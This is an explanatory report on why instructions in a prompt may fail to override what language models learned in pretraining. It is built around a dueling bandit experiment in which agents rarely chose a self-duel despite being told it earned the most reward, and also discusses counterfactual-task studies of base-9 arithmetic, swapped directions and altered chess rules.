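# Why instructions in a prompt may fail to override what a language model learned in pretraining

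## Background: pretraining, prompts and in-context learning

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can correctly repeat a rule from its instructions when asked and then follow a different one. The rule it follows is often the one that holds in most of the text it learned from.

A recent example comes from atomic chess, where a capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece and most of the pieces around it, but players write down their moves exactly as in ordinary chess. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, ICML 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under the atomic rules. Even when given the atomic rule word for word, the two models lost on average 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under that rule as under ordinary chess. Sometimes a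 model explained why a move broke the rule and then submitted that move.

In an older experiment, reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with altered rules. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 8 + 1 is written 10. To check whether the models had simply misread the rule, the researchers also asked them an easier question, which whole number comes after a given one in that base. The models mostly scored better than chance on the altered tasks, so the new rules had an effect, but they scored consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions.

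### Learning to predict text

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns every possible passage a probability, which is high for passages that resemble what people write and close to zero for gibberish. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, the name DEEPSEEK may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

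Developers produce this distribution in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

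p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the converse point that any distribution over whole texts contains a distribution over continuations for every opening. To write, the model picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training usually aims to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gave to x. For a single token, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An algorithm lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had 175 billion weights.

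The loss is an average over the training text, so a common pattern affects it more than a rare one. If one pattern appears in one passage per thousand and another in one per ten million, the same improvement per passage lowers the average loss 10,000 times as much for the first pattern as for the second.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked when a model learns each token during training and found that it learns frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on rare information, reports that rare facts often take disproportionately more data to learn. Kalai and colleagues mathematically analyze the extreme case, in which a fact appears only once in the training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in many places. But if 20% of the birthdays in the training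 data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That last figure is a lower bound from a simplified model, not an observation, and it concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names. By contrast, a language model may get a sum right without having seen it before, because millions of other sums follow the same procedure. Rarity therefore does the most harm when a model can't use more common examples to work out the rare item. It is harder to determine how far a model can use common tasks to work out an unusual one.

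### From pretrained model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent by further changing its weights. It uses less computing power than pretraining but more human labour.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of texts, such as good answers to requests. They combine this with reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from people who compare answers or, for work such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

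Post-training also makes a model's probabilities reflect its pretraining text less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right. Afterwards, it was less well calibrated. When a finished assistant shows a stubborn habit, pretraining is the first cause to suspect, but post-training may also be responsible.

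After training, a user interacts with the model through the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt from the company that runs the service, which sets standing rules such as the tone to take, the tools available or the topics to avoid. The user's message follows. The network receives both parts as one sequence of tokens, and the model learns largely through post-training to treat a line in the system prompt as a rule to obey rather than as more text to continue.

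A rule in the system prompt changes what the network computes in that conversation, but it does not change the weights. The weights still contain everything learned in pretraining and post-training when the model processes the rule, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

### In-context learning: demonstrations and instructions

A prompt can nevertheless change a model's behaviour a great deal. Take this one, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use as their standard example:

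```
hello -> bonjour
thank you -> merci
goodbye ->
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir". No line names the task, and the model has only two worked pairs of input and output to go on. Such pairs are demonstrations, and a prompt that contains a few of them is a few-shot prompt. The same task can also go into words:

```
Translate English to French: goodbye
```

This second prompt is an instruction, and it should lead to the same answer as the first. The first prompt gives examples of a relation, from which the model must infer what the relation is. The instruction names the relation, and it works only if training has linked the words "translate", "English" and "French" to the right behaviour.

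In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by the text of the prompt, with no change to the weights. Some researchers use the term only for few-shot prompts. Lampinen and colleagues argue that it should also cover instructions, role play and even matching a pronoun to its noun, since in all these cases earlier text makes later text easier to predict. The wider definition suits this report better because the question here is how much a stated rule, which is an instruction, can change what a model does.

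Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on smaller models, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on over two dozen sets of language tasks. The paper compared three conditions: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one demonstration (one-shot), and as many demonstrations as fitted into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. The number of demonstrations was limited because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read far more.

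"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also notes that instructions without examples can be unclear even to people. A person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include. A demonstration shows these details, so the prompt doesn't have to describe them.

To explain why training on text prediction produces this ability, Lampinen and colleagues point to the structure of ordinary writing. After "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet", a model that has picked up the parallel will predict an animal and have a lower loss than a model that has not. Documents are full of such parallels, along with lists, glossaries and exercises that repeat one relation many times. A network that learns to use earlier lines of a text to predict later ones lowers its loss on all of these, and a few-shot prompt has the same kind of structure.

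How the model uses the demonstrations is less clear. It may work out the task from them on the spot, or it may recognise a task that appeared many times in pretraining, in which case the demonstrations only show which task the user wants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second view, that the examples activate the right part of the knowledge already in the weights. Brown and colleagues were more cautious and chose terms that cover both possibilities. The difference hardly matters for translation into French, since the web is full of French, but it matters a great deal for a task that was scarce or absent in the training text, because there may be nothing for the model to recognise.

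### Reasoning before an answer, and acting in a loop

Until about 2022, people usually took the first thing a model wrote as its answer. Researchers then found that models solve more problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two early methods for prompting a model to do this. Wei and colleagues put demonstrations in the prompt that included the steps as well as the answer. Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough. Developers now train reasoning models to write a chain of thought without being asked.

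The steps help because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues asked language models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The model had received the word as tokens, and spelling it out gave it separate letters to count.

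A chain of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive, or it can build on a false assumption, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it. Even a sound chain only makes some answers more probable than others, without determining which one the model produces.

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer in text. Software, often called scaffolding, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a chessboard. The model receives a goal, the rules and a record of events so far, then writes its reasoning along with an action in a fixed format (a tool call). The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

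Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a small agent of this type in *Beyond Numeric Rewards*. In each round, the model picked two options from a list for a noisy comparison, with the aim of finding the best option over many rounds. Its prompt contained a description of the problem, a summary of all earlier comparisons and a request to reason step by step. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so anything the agent learned about the options had to come through in-context learning.

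When an agent states a rule but doesn't follow it, an observer can see the mismatch by comparing its reasoning with its tool call, which are separate outputs. Co and Konuganti did this with the chess moves. The mismatch also matters more than it would in a chat, where a user can ignore a wrong sentence, because software carries out a tool call even if the model has just written advice against the move.

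### Expectations and unfamiliar tasks

In everyday terms, a prior is what someone expects before hearing anything about the case at hand. A driver from Paris who hires a car in London has a prior for driving on the right, even though they know that traffic there keeps to the left. Language models have similar priors from pretraining. Unless the prompt indicates otherwise, they treat numbers as base 10 and give the first item of a Python list the index 0. Wu and colleagues also changed the indexing rule, using an invented language called "ThonPy" that is identical to Python except that it counts from 1.

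An input is out of distribution, loosely, when it is unlike the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which they think may be unlikely in the training data and may cause some models to answer wrongly. The example is open to doubt, since the riddle is old and appears in many books. Comparing two pounds of feathers with one pound of lead would be a better example, because nearly every word is familiar but the familiar answer ("they weigh the same") is wrong.

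The feathers example shows that a task can be hard for a model in two ways. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish them in writing that in-context learning may fail on tasks "sufficiently far from (or in conflict with) the training distribution". A model has learned little that helps with a task far from its training text, whereas on a task that conflicts with that text, much of what it has learned favors a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues appealed to both difficulties when their agents kept assuming that an option cannot be compared with itself, although the prompt explicitly called for such comparisons. They argued that the models had probably seen few such problems and that the instructions could not fully override the resulting bias.

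## The dueling bandit experiment

In an experiment first posted in July 2024 and last revised in June 2025, Xia and colleagues tested whether a language model can make good decisions when it learns only which of two options won each comparison. Their best agent usually identified the best option quickly, but then kept comparing it with the runner-up instead of choosing it for both sides.

### The problem

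The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit," a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and can pull one arm at a time. Exploiting means pulling the arm that has paid best so far, and exploring means pulling another one to learn more about it. Exploring makes the gambler more likely to find the best machine, but a gambler who never stops exploring keeps playing worse ones.

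In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees the reward from each pull. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a version in which the learner sees only which of two arms won a comparison, called a duel. Their main example is a company that has just installed a search engine on its internal network and must choose among several ranking methods. Users don't score search results, but the search engine can mix the results of two methods in one list and record which ones the user clicks. Each search is then a duel between two methods. Duels are noisy because users sometimes click a result from the worse method.

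The chance that arm i beats arm j is

P(i beats j) = 1/2 + ε(i, j)

where ε lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If arm i wins 70% of its duels against arm j, then ε(i, j) is 0.2 and ε(j, i) is −0.2. Xia and colleagues assumed that one arm, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. The formulas below call it b*.

The experiment only makes sense if an arm may duel itself, which the standard problem allows. Yue and colleagues define a duel as a comparison between two bandits, "possibly the same bandit with itself". In their solution, the learner explores until it can identify a best arm, then pairs that arm with itself in every remaining round. In the search engine example, the company then stops testing and shows everyone the best method's results, since mixing a list with itself changes nothing. The learner gains no information from a self-duel, because each side has an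 even chance of winning (ε(i, i) must equal its own negative, so it is zero).

### Strong and weak regret

Regret measures how much a learner has lost compared with choosing the best arm all along. Yue and colleagues define two versions, and Xia and colleagues use both. If the learner picks arms a and c in round t, then over T rounds

strong regret = Σₜ [ε(b*, aₜ) + ε(b*, cₜ)]

weak regret = Σₜ min[ε(b*, aₜ), ε(b*, cₜ)]

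Strong regret counts both arms, and weak regret counts only the better one. Chen and Frazier (2017) point out in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* that a round adds strong regret unless both arms are the Condorcet winner, but adds no weak regret if either arm is. A learner that always picks two different arms can therefore stop adding weak regret once it finds the Condorcet winner, but it adds strong regret in every round.

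Weak regret suits a service that shows a user two films and lets them watch the better one. In the search engine example, users get a mixture of both lists, so a bad second arm worsens their results and strong regret is the better measure.

Weak and strong regret also grow differently over time. Chen and Frazier give an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a limit that depends only on the number of arms, however long it runs. Yue and colleagues proved that strong regret grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds, and gave an algorithm that matches this rate. Doubling the rounds from 2,000 to 4,000 raises log T by only about 9%, but it roughly doubles the strong regret of an agent that never settles on a self-duel.

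The agents' task was to keep strong regret low, although their prompt did not use the term. It defined the reward in a round as the sum of the two chosen arms' chances of beating the best arm. Each of those chances equals 1/2 − ε(b*, arm), so

reward in a round = 1 − strong regret in that round

The highest possible reward is 1, and only a self-duel of the best arm earns it.

### Prompt and set-up

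Xia and colleagues tested five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the early reasoning model o1-preview and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each model completed five runs of 2,000 rounds with five arms. For comparison, the researchers ran nine standard dueling bandit algorithms 20 times each.

In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a dueling bandit algorithm with five arms, explained what a Condorcet winner is, defined the reward, and stated that the maximum reward is "achieved if the best arm duels against itself". The summary of past duels included the win rates so far. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model picked its most probable token at each step and the five runs differed mainly in the random outcomes of the duels.

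To generate the duels, the researchers gave each arm a strength θ and let arm i beat arm j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ), following the standard Bradley-Terry model. In Transitive-Easy, the easier of the two main set-ups, the strengths were 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They shuffled the arms' numbers, which made Arm 5 the strongest, followed by Arms 3, 2, 1 and 4. Arm 5 therefore beats Arm 3 with probability 1/1.4, or 0.714, and ε(5, 3) is 0.214.

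These strengths determine what each choice costs on average:

| Choice in every round | Reward per round | Strong regret per round | Weak regret per round | Strong regret over 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 5 and Arm 5 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 5 and Arm 3 | 0.786 | 0.214 | 0 | 429 |
| Arm 3 and Arm 3 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.214 | 857 |
| Arm 3 and Arm 2 | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.214 | 967 |
| Two different arms at random | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.151 | 981 |

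Suppose an agent knew from the first round that Arm 5 was best but always paired it with another arm. Its weak regret would be zero, but its strong regret would be at least 429, about 44% of the strong regret from picking pairs at random.

Regret depends on how close the arms are in strength. In the other main set-up, Transitive-Hard, the strengths were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so pairing the best arm with the second-best adds only 0.056 regret per round, or 111 over 2,000 rounds.

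### What the agents did

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest weak regret of all the models and algorithms in every round of both set-ups. For the first 20 rounds, its strong regret was also about equal to or lower than that of the two best standard algorithms, but it then kept rising in a nearly straight line. The model quickly narrowed its choices to a few arms, usually including the best one, and compared these repeatedly.

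In the first version of the experiment, the researchers extended some runs to 3,000 rounds, but GPT-4 Turbo still hadn't settled on one arm and paired it with itself, which they call convergence. They also report that emphatic commands, exclamation marks and quotation marks in the prompt did not lead to convergence.

The paper includes some of the agents' reasoning. In one round, GPT-4 Turbo correctly named Arm 5 as the likely Condorcet winner, with a win rate above 50% against every other arm. It then chose Arm 5 and Arm 3, on the grounds that more testing could "confirm stability in the empirical probabilities". It did not mention the option of dueling Arm 5 against itself.

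The reasoning model o1-preview paired the best arm with itself more often than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also picked two inferior arms more often, which gave it a higher weak regret. In one such round, it identified Arm 5 as the likely winner and restated the goal as choosing the two arms with the highest combined chance of beating the best arm. It then listed the other four arms' win rates against Arm 5 and chose Arm 3 and Arm 2, whose rates of 0.34 and 0.25 add up to 0.59. The list left out Arm 5's even chance (0.5) against itself. With that included, the total is 0.84 for Arm 5 paired with Arm 3, and 1 for Arm 5 paired with itself.

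Both models sometimes chose correctly. In one round, GPT-4 Turbo chose Arm 5 twice and explained that this gave the highest reward. So did o1-preview, after repeating the sentence in its instructions about the self-duel.

In the transcript where o1-preview succeeded, Arm 5 had won 75% of its duels against Arm 1, 75% against Arm 2, 64% against Arm 3 and all of its duels against Arm 4. In the transcript where it failed, the figures were the same except for 66% against Arm 3, which was slightly better evidence for Arm 5, so the evidence can't explain the difference. The model mentioned the self-duel rule in its reasoning in the successful round, and in the other it worked only from the definition of the reward. Two transcripts are too few to show that this is the usual pattern, but they do show that the same model can succeed or fail with the same rule.

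The researchers also followed the system prompt with a direct question, "Can an arm duel against itself?" They printed four answers from GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview. Two, identical word for word, said it could not because a duel involves two different entities. The other two said it would make no sense in a typical dueling bandit problem. All four answers contradicted the system prompt, and the claim about the typical problem also contradicts Yue and colleagues' definition.

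The models added that an arm would always beat itself, which is also wrong, since each side of a self-duel has a 50% chance of winning. The claim is an odd reason to avoid self-duels, because an arm certain to beat the best arm would earn even more than the prompt promised.

These answers are the clearest evidence that the models had a default assumption about duels. But the researchers selected these examples, so the answers don't show how often the models would respond this way. They also don't show how many of the choices over 2,000 rounds came from the assumption.

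### Other explanations

The prompt also contains an instruction that conflicts with the hint about the maximum reward. After describing the history of past duels, it tells the model to "choose 2 arms to duel against each other", which most readers would take to mean two different arms. An agent that picks Arm 5 and Arm 3 follows this instruction and ignores only the hint. At least part of the apparent resistance to one instruction could therefore come from following another.

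The definition of the reward has a similar problem. It describes the two chosen arms as "beating the best arm", which sounds as though the best arm were the opponent and the model had to find two challengers. One would expect a model that read it this way to choose Arm 3 and Arm 2, as o1-preview did. Someone new to dueling bandits could make the same mistake, as could an expert reading in a hurry.

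The summary of past duels may have made things worse. Five arms form ten pairs of different arms, and the summary listed only those, so a model that looked through it for the most promising pair would not find Arm 5 against Arm 5. Each line also works a little like a demonstration of a duel between two different arms. In that case the model would be learning the wrong rule from the prompt rather than from pretraining.

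Another possible explanation is that the agent explores too much. A self-duel yields no information, so an agent that chooses duels to gain information will avoid self-duels even if it interprets the rules as allowing them. GPT-4 Turbo gave this reason for choosing Arm 3 as the opponent. All four answers to the direct question also mention information, even those that call a self-duel impossible.

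The agent explored far more than it needed to, though some exploration is reasonable. Suppose it is unsure only whether Arm 5 or Arm 3 is better, and that the better one wins 71.4% of their duels. Pairing them earns 0.214 less reward in that round than the best pairing would, whichever arm is better. Pairing Arm 5 with itself loses nothing if Arm 5 is better and 0.429 if Arm 3 is. Once Arm 5 is more likely than not to be better, the self-duel therefore has the higher expected reward for that round, and the only good reason to pair the two arms is to learn something useful for later rounds.

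That reason soon stops applying. After 100 duels between the two, Arm 5 will on average have won about 71. If the arms were equally strong, a given arm would win at least that many fewer than once in 50,000 times. Towards round 2,000, there is also little time left to use new information. GPT-4 Turbo's strong regret kept rising throughout, so it wasn't balancing information against reward sensibly. But it could have been testing too much, which is a different fault from believing that an arm can't duel itself.

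Language models also have trouble settling on an option in tests without self-duels. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 ordinary bandit problems, where the rules clearly allow an agent to commit to the best arm by pulling it repeatedly. GPT-4 did best when it received a summary of past results and reasoned before each choice, a prompt design that Xia and colleagues adopted. Most other combinations of model and prompt failed. Some agents never went back to the best arm after the first few rounds, and others failed to converge because they pulled all the arms about equally often.

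Xia and colleagues found a related weakness in their own agents, which relied too heavily on early results. When they added a false history to the prompt, in which each of the worse arms had beaten the best arm ten times, GPT-4 Turbo spent long stretches comparing the worse arms. Explaining this requires no assumption about self-duels, because the agent had already failed at the earlier step of finding the best arm.

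In another of their tests, they changed the prompt so that the model had to minimise the reward, and it consistently recommended inferior arms after its exploration phase. The agent could therefore follow an instruction that reversed the usual aim of a bandit problem, so the problem with self-duels was more specific than a general failure to use the system prompt.

A few changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

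- Tell the model that it may pick the same arm twice, and remove the line about arms that duel "each other". If the agent then converges, the original wording was to blame.
- Keep the same payoffs but drop the word "duel", for example by asking the model to fill two slots on a page from a list of items. An assumption about duels should then have little effect, while a habit of over-exploring should remain.
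- Give the model a finished history and a single last round. Information has no value at that point, so an agent that still picks two different arms can't be gathering it for later use.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests exploration and exploitation separately on another kind of bandit problem. In its exploitation test, the model receives a record of situations, actions and rewards, and only has to name the best action for a new situation. The same approach would suit dueling bandits, where weakness in either skill can cause a failure to converge over 2,000 rounds.

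Xia and colleagues also did not count how often dueling bandits, or self-duels in particular, appear in any model's pretraining data, although their explanation depends on this frequency. It is plausible that they are rare, since the subject belongs to a small branch of machine learning. Still, the models' answers refer to the "traditional" problem and its "typical setup", so the models had apparently encountered the subject or something close to it. The models' main objection came from the ordinary meaning of "duel", which is common in books and on the web.

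### Later tests

No one appears to have repeated the self-duel test on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the finding rests on five models that are now old, and mostly on two of them. It doesn't show whether current models still make the same mistake, or how often.

Later research on language models and bandits has mostly asked other questions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used tasks including a film recommendation problem that Nie and colleagues had released in 2024. Over 50 rounds, the agent reads a description of a user, including age, profession and tastes, and recommends one of 5, 10 or 20 films. A greedy agent favours whatever has looked best so far and explores too little, which is nearly the opposite of how GPT-4 Turbo kept comparing options. Language models therefore don't consistently explore too much or too little, and which fault appears may depend on the model and the task.

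*TextBandit* (Damerla, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with feedback in words, without any numbers. Most of them did worse than standard algorithms, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the best arm 89.2% of the time. So at least one small model can stay with a good option in an ordinary bandit problem, where it only has to repeat a choice and doesn't have to pick an odd-looking pair.

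The closest follow-up is *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025; final version July 2026). Sun and colleagues had the language model predict how good each arm is and a classical algorithm choose the arms, and they included a version for dueling bandits. In their tests, this worked better than asking the model to choose an arm directly, especially when the descriptions of the arms contained no useful information. Because the algorithm makes the choice, these results don't show whether a newer model would pick a self-duel. Xia and colleagues' own remedy, a system called LEAD, also combines a language model with a classical algorithm.

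Co and Konuganti found the same kind of gap between a stated rule and a chosen action when they tested models from 2026 on atomic chess, which changes the rules of ordinary chess. The comparison with self-duels is limited, though, because the models have seen a vast number of ordinary chess games and so have a detailed habit to fall back on, while a dueling bandit agent has at most a vague idea of what a duel is.

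### The argument in five premises

In the first version of their paper, Xia and colleagues blamed the failure to converge on language models being trained to predict words rather than make decisions. That explanation is not enough on its own, because the same training produced an agent that beat every standard algorithm on weak regret and one that sometimes chose the self-duel.

Their later explanation is more specific. Step by step, with the links that the argument needs, it runs as follows:

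1. The model holds a wrong default assumption about the task, namely that an arm cannot duel itself.
2. It holds this assumption because the task is rare in its pretraining data, and so out of distribution.
3. In-context learning cannot generalise to tasks that are out of distribution in this sense.
4. An instruction in the prompt works by in-context learning.
5. When the model acts against the instruction, this shows that the assumption has survived the instruction.

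Therefore, instructions in the prompt cannot fully override the assumption.

The experiment bears directly on premises 1 and 5. The models' answers to the direct question support the claim that they held the assumption. Their choices are weaker evidence that the assumption persisted, because a confusing prompt or a habit of over-exploring would lead to much the same behavior.

The other three premises need support from elsewhere. Checking the claim that the task is rare would require looking at pretraining data. Xia and colleagues rely on a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues for the limits of in-context learning, but that paper did not test dueling bandits. Premise 4 matters because the agents received the self-duel rule as a sentence, while much of the research on in-context learning is about learning from examples. If a model handles a stated rule differently from examples, a limit on learning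 from examples may not apply to the rule.

Both GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview sometimes chose Arm 5 twice and cited the reward as their reason. This behaviour fits the conclusion, where "fully" implies that an instruction overrides the assumption only some of the time. It fits less well with premise 3 if "cannot generalise" means that the prompt has no effect on an unfamiliar task.

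## What a pretraining prior is

According to premise 1, the agents already assumed that an arm cannot duel itself before they saw the dueling bandit problem. Other faults can lead to the same choices, so it helps to define a prior exactly before looking for one.

### Two definitions

Under the behavioural definition, a model's prior on some matter is the probability it gives to each possible answer when the prompt doesn't specify that matter. For example, "What is 75 + 48?" doesn't specify the number base. A model that answers 123 has added in base 10, so base 10 is its default assumption.

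The latent-task definition treats the base as a hidden part of the task that the model has to infer. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function that turns an input x into an output y in a "world" w, which is their name for background conditions such as the number base. In a footnote, they give a formula for how examples of a task arise:

P(w) × P(x | w) × P(y | x, w)

We can model each example in written text as generated in three steps: first a world w, then a question someone might ask in that world, then an answer that is correct in that world. The prior, P(w), is the probability of each world before anyone has seen the question. Wu and colleagues call the conditions behind most examples in written text the "default world".

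Someone who sees only the question can work backwards to the likely world, and from there to an answer:

P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, w) × P(w | x), summed over all worlds w

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of the sums in a body of text are in base 10, 1% in base 9 and 1% in base 8. Base 8 has no digit 8, so 75 + 48 can't be a base-8 sum. If these two numbers are equally common in base-9 and base-10 sums, the probability of base 10 is now 98/99. A model that had learned this text perfectly would answer 123 about 99% of the time and 134, the base-9 answer, about 1% of the time. Its answers depend on P(w) and on the evidence in the question. An instruction such as "these numbers are in base 9" adds evidence to the same calculation.

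Behaviour can still be a poor guide to P(w). At temperature 0, a model prints only its most probable answer, so a 51% prior for base 10 looks the same as a 99% prior. Some questions, such as 34 + 21, provide no evidence because the answer is 55 in both base 9 and base 10. A model could also correctly assign base 9 a probability of 1 but be bad at adding in that base. P(w | x) would then be right and P(y | x, w) wrong.

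The latent-task definition also has a weakness, because its formula can describe a model's answers well even if the network contains nothing like a list of worlds and their probabilities.

### Ignorance, facts and word meanings

A model that is merely ignorant has no settled answer, so its answers will differ if someone asks it the same thing many times with varied wording and a temperature above 0. A model with a strong prior will keep giving the same answer. Yes-or-no questions can hide this difference. In one task, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 scored 88% with the normal starting position and 54% with the altered one. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%. With the altered position, GPT-4 may have been guessing, or it may have applied the normal rules to some of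 the openings.

A stored fact is knowledge about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A prior is an assumption about which conditions apply to the task. A fact can act as a prior when the model uses it in place of what the prompt stipulates. Wu and colleagues looked for this in logic problems where the model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true in real life. All four models were right more often when the correct answer matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true, and also when more of the premises were true.

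*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger effect in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on problems whose premises contradict known facts, and the 3-billion-weight model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper's conclusion that the models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge" is too strong, because both still solved more than a third of the problems that contradicted known facts.

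A default assumption can also come from the ordinary meaning of a word. Wu and colleagues asked models to work out the coordinates of objects in a room from directions such as "north" and "east" after changing which way those words pointed. With east and west swapped, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 23%, although it correctly stated the new directions every time. A word's ordinary meaning counts as a prior under both definitions. The model learned it from every training text that uses the word, so it can apply that meaning to a task it has never seen.

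Redefining a word doesn't always lower a model's score. Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% on the ordinary version, below GPT-4, but 91% when all the directions were reversed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have had different training data. They also cite earlier evidence that larger models can do worse on tasks that contradict their pretraining text, because they rely on that text more.

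### Changing one rule

One way to detect a prior is to change one rule of a task the model does well and measure how much its accuracy drops. The test also needs a comprehension check, like the easier question that Wu and colleagues asked about each new rule. The errors provide further evidence, because a model that is still following the old rule should give the old rule's answers.

Take 75 + 48 in base 9. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, or one nine and three, which gives 134. Different mistakes lead to different wrong answers:

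| Answer | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| 134 | Correct base-9 addition |
| 123 | Base-10 addition throughout |
| 124 | Correct right-hand column, then either a forgotten carry or base 10 in the left-hand column |
| 112 | Converting both numbers to base 10 (68 and 44), adding them and forgetting to convert back |

An answer of 123 points to the pretraining prior. A model that answers 112 has applied the rule but not finished the calculation, which is nearly the opposite error. A single answer of 124 could come from a forgotten carry or a lapse into base 10, so a tester would need many sums to tell which.

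The table below gives GPT-4's accuracy on seven of the eleven tasks when Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Locating objects | East and west swapped | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
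| Finding a missing card in the game SET | Numbers must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a melody | Different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging logical conclusions | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 passed the checks far more often than it solved the tasks, so misreading can't explain most of the gap. The checks matter more for weaker models. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right but also failed over half of the base-9 checks, so it may not have understood what base 9 was.

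Part of the gap may come from difficulty. Wu and colleagues note that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and that naming a note in another key may take two steps, first recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it. But they attribute the gap mainly to methods that work only under the default conditions. A model could know that it should be working in base 9 and still have no good method for it. In the formula, this would be an error in P(y | x, w) rather than a wrong assumption about the world.

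The drawing task separates these explanations better than the accuracy figures for addition. GPT-4 had to write code that drew an object upside down. As a comprehension check, it also had to draw a line across the top of the canvas. It passed the check 99% of the time, but it often drew objects such as houses and penguins the right way up, which is an old-rule error. It turned some other objects over but drew them badly.

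The scores for different kinds of object suggest how much each fault contributed. For objects with no usual way up, any orientation counted as correct, so the fall in accuracy from 76% to 58% must be due to worse drawing. For objects with a usual way up, accuracy fell from 93% to 44%. The objects were different, so the two drops are only roughly comparable, but much of the extra loss probably came from drawing things upright.

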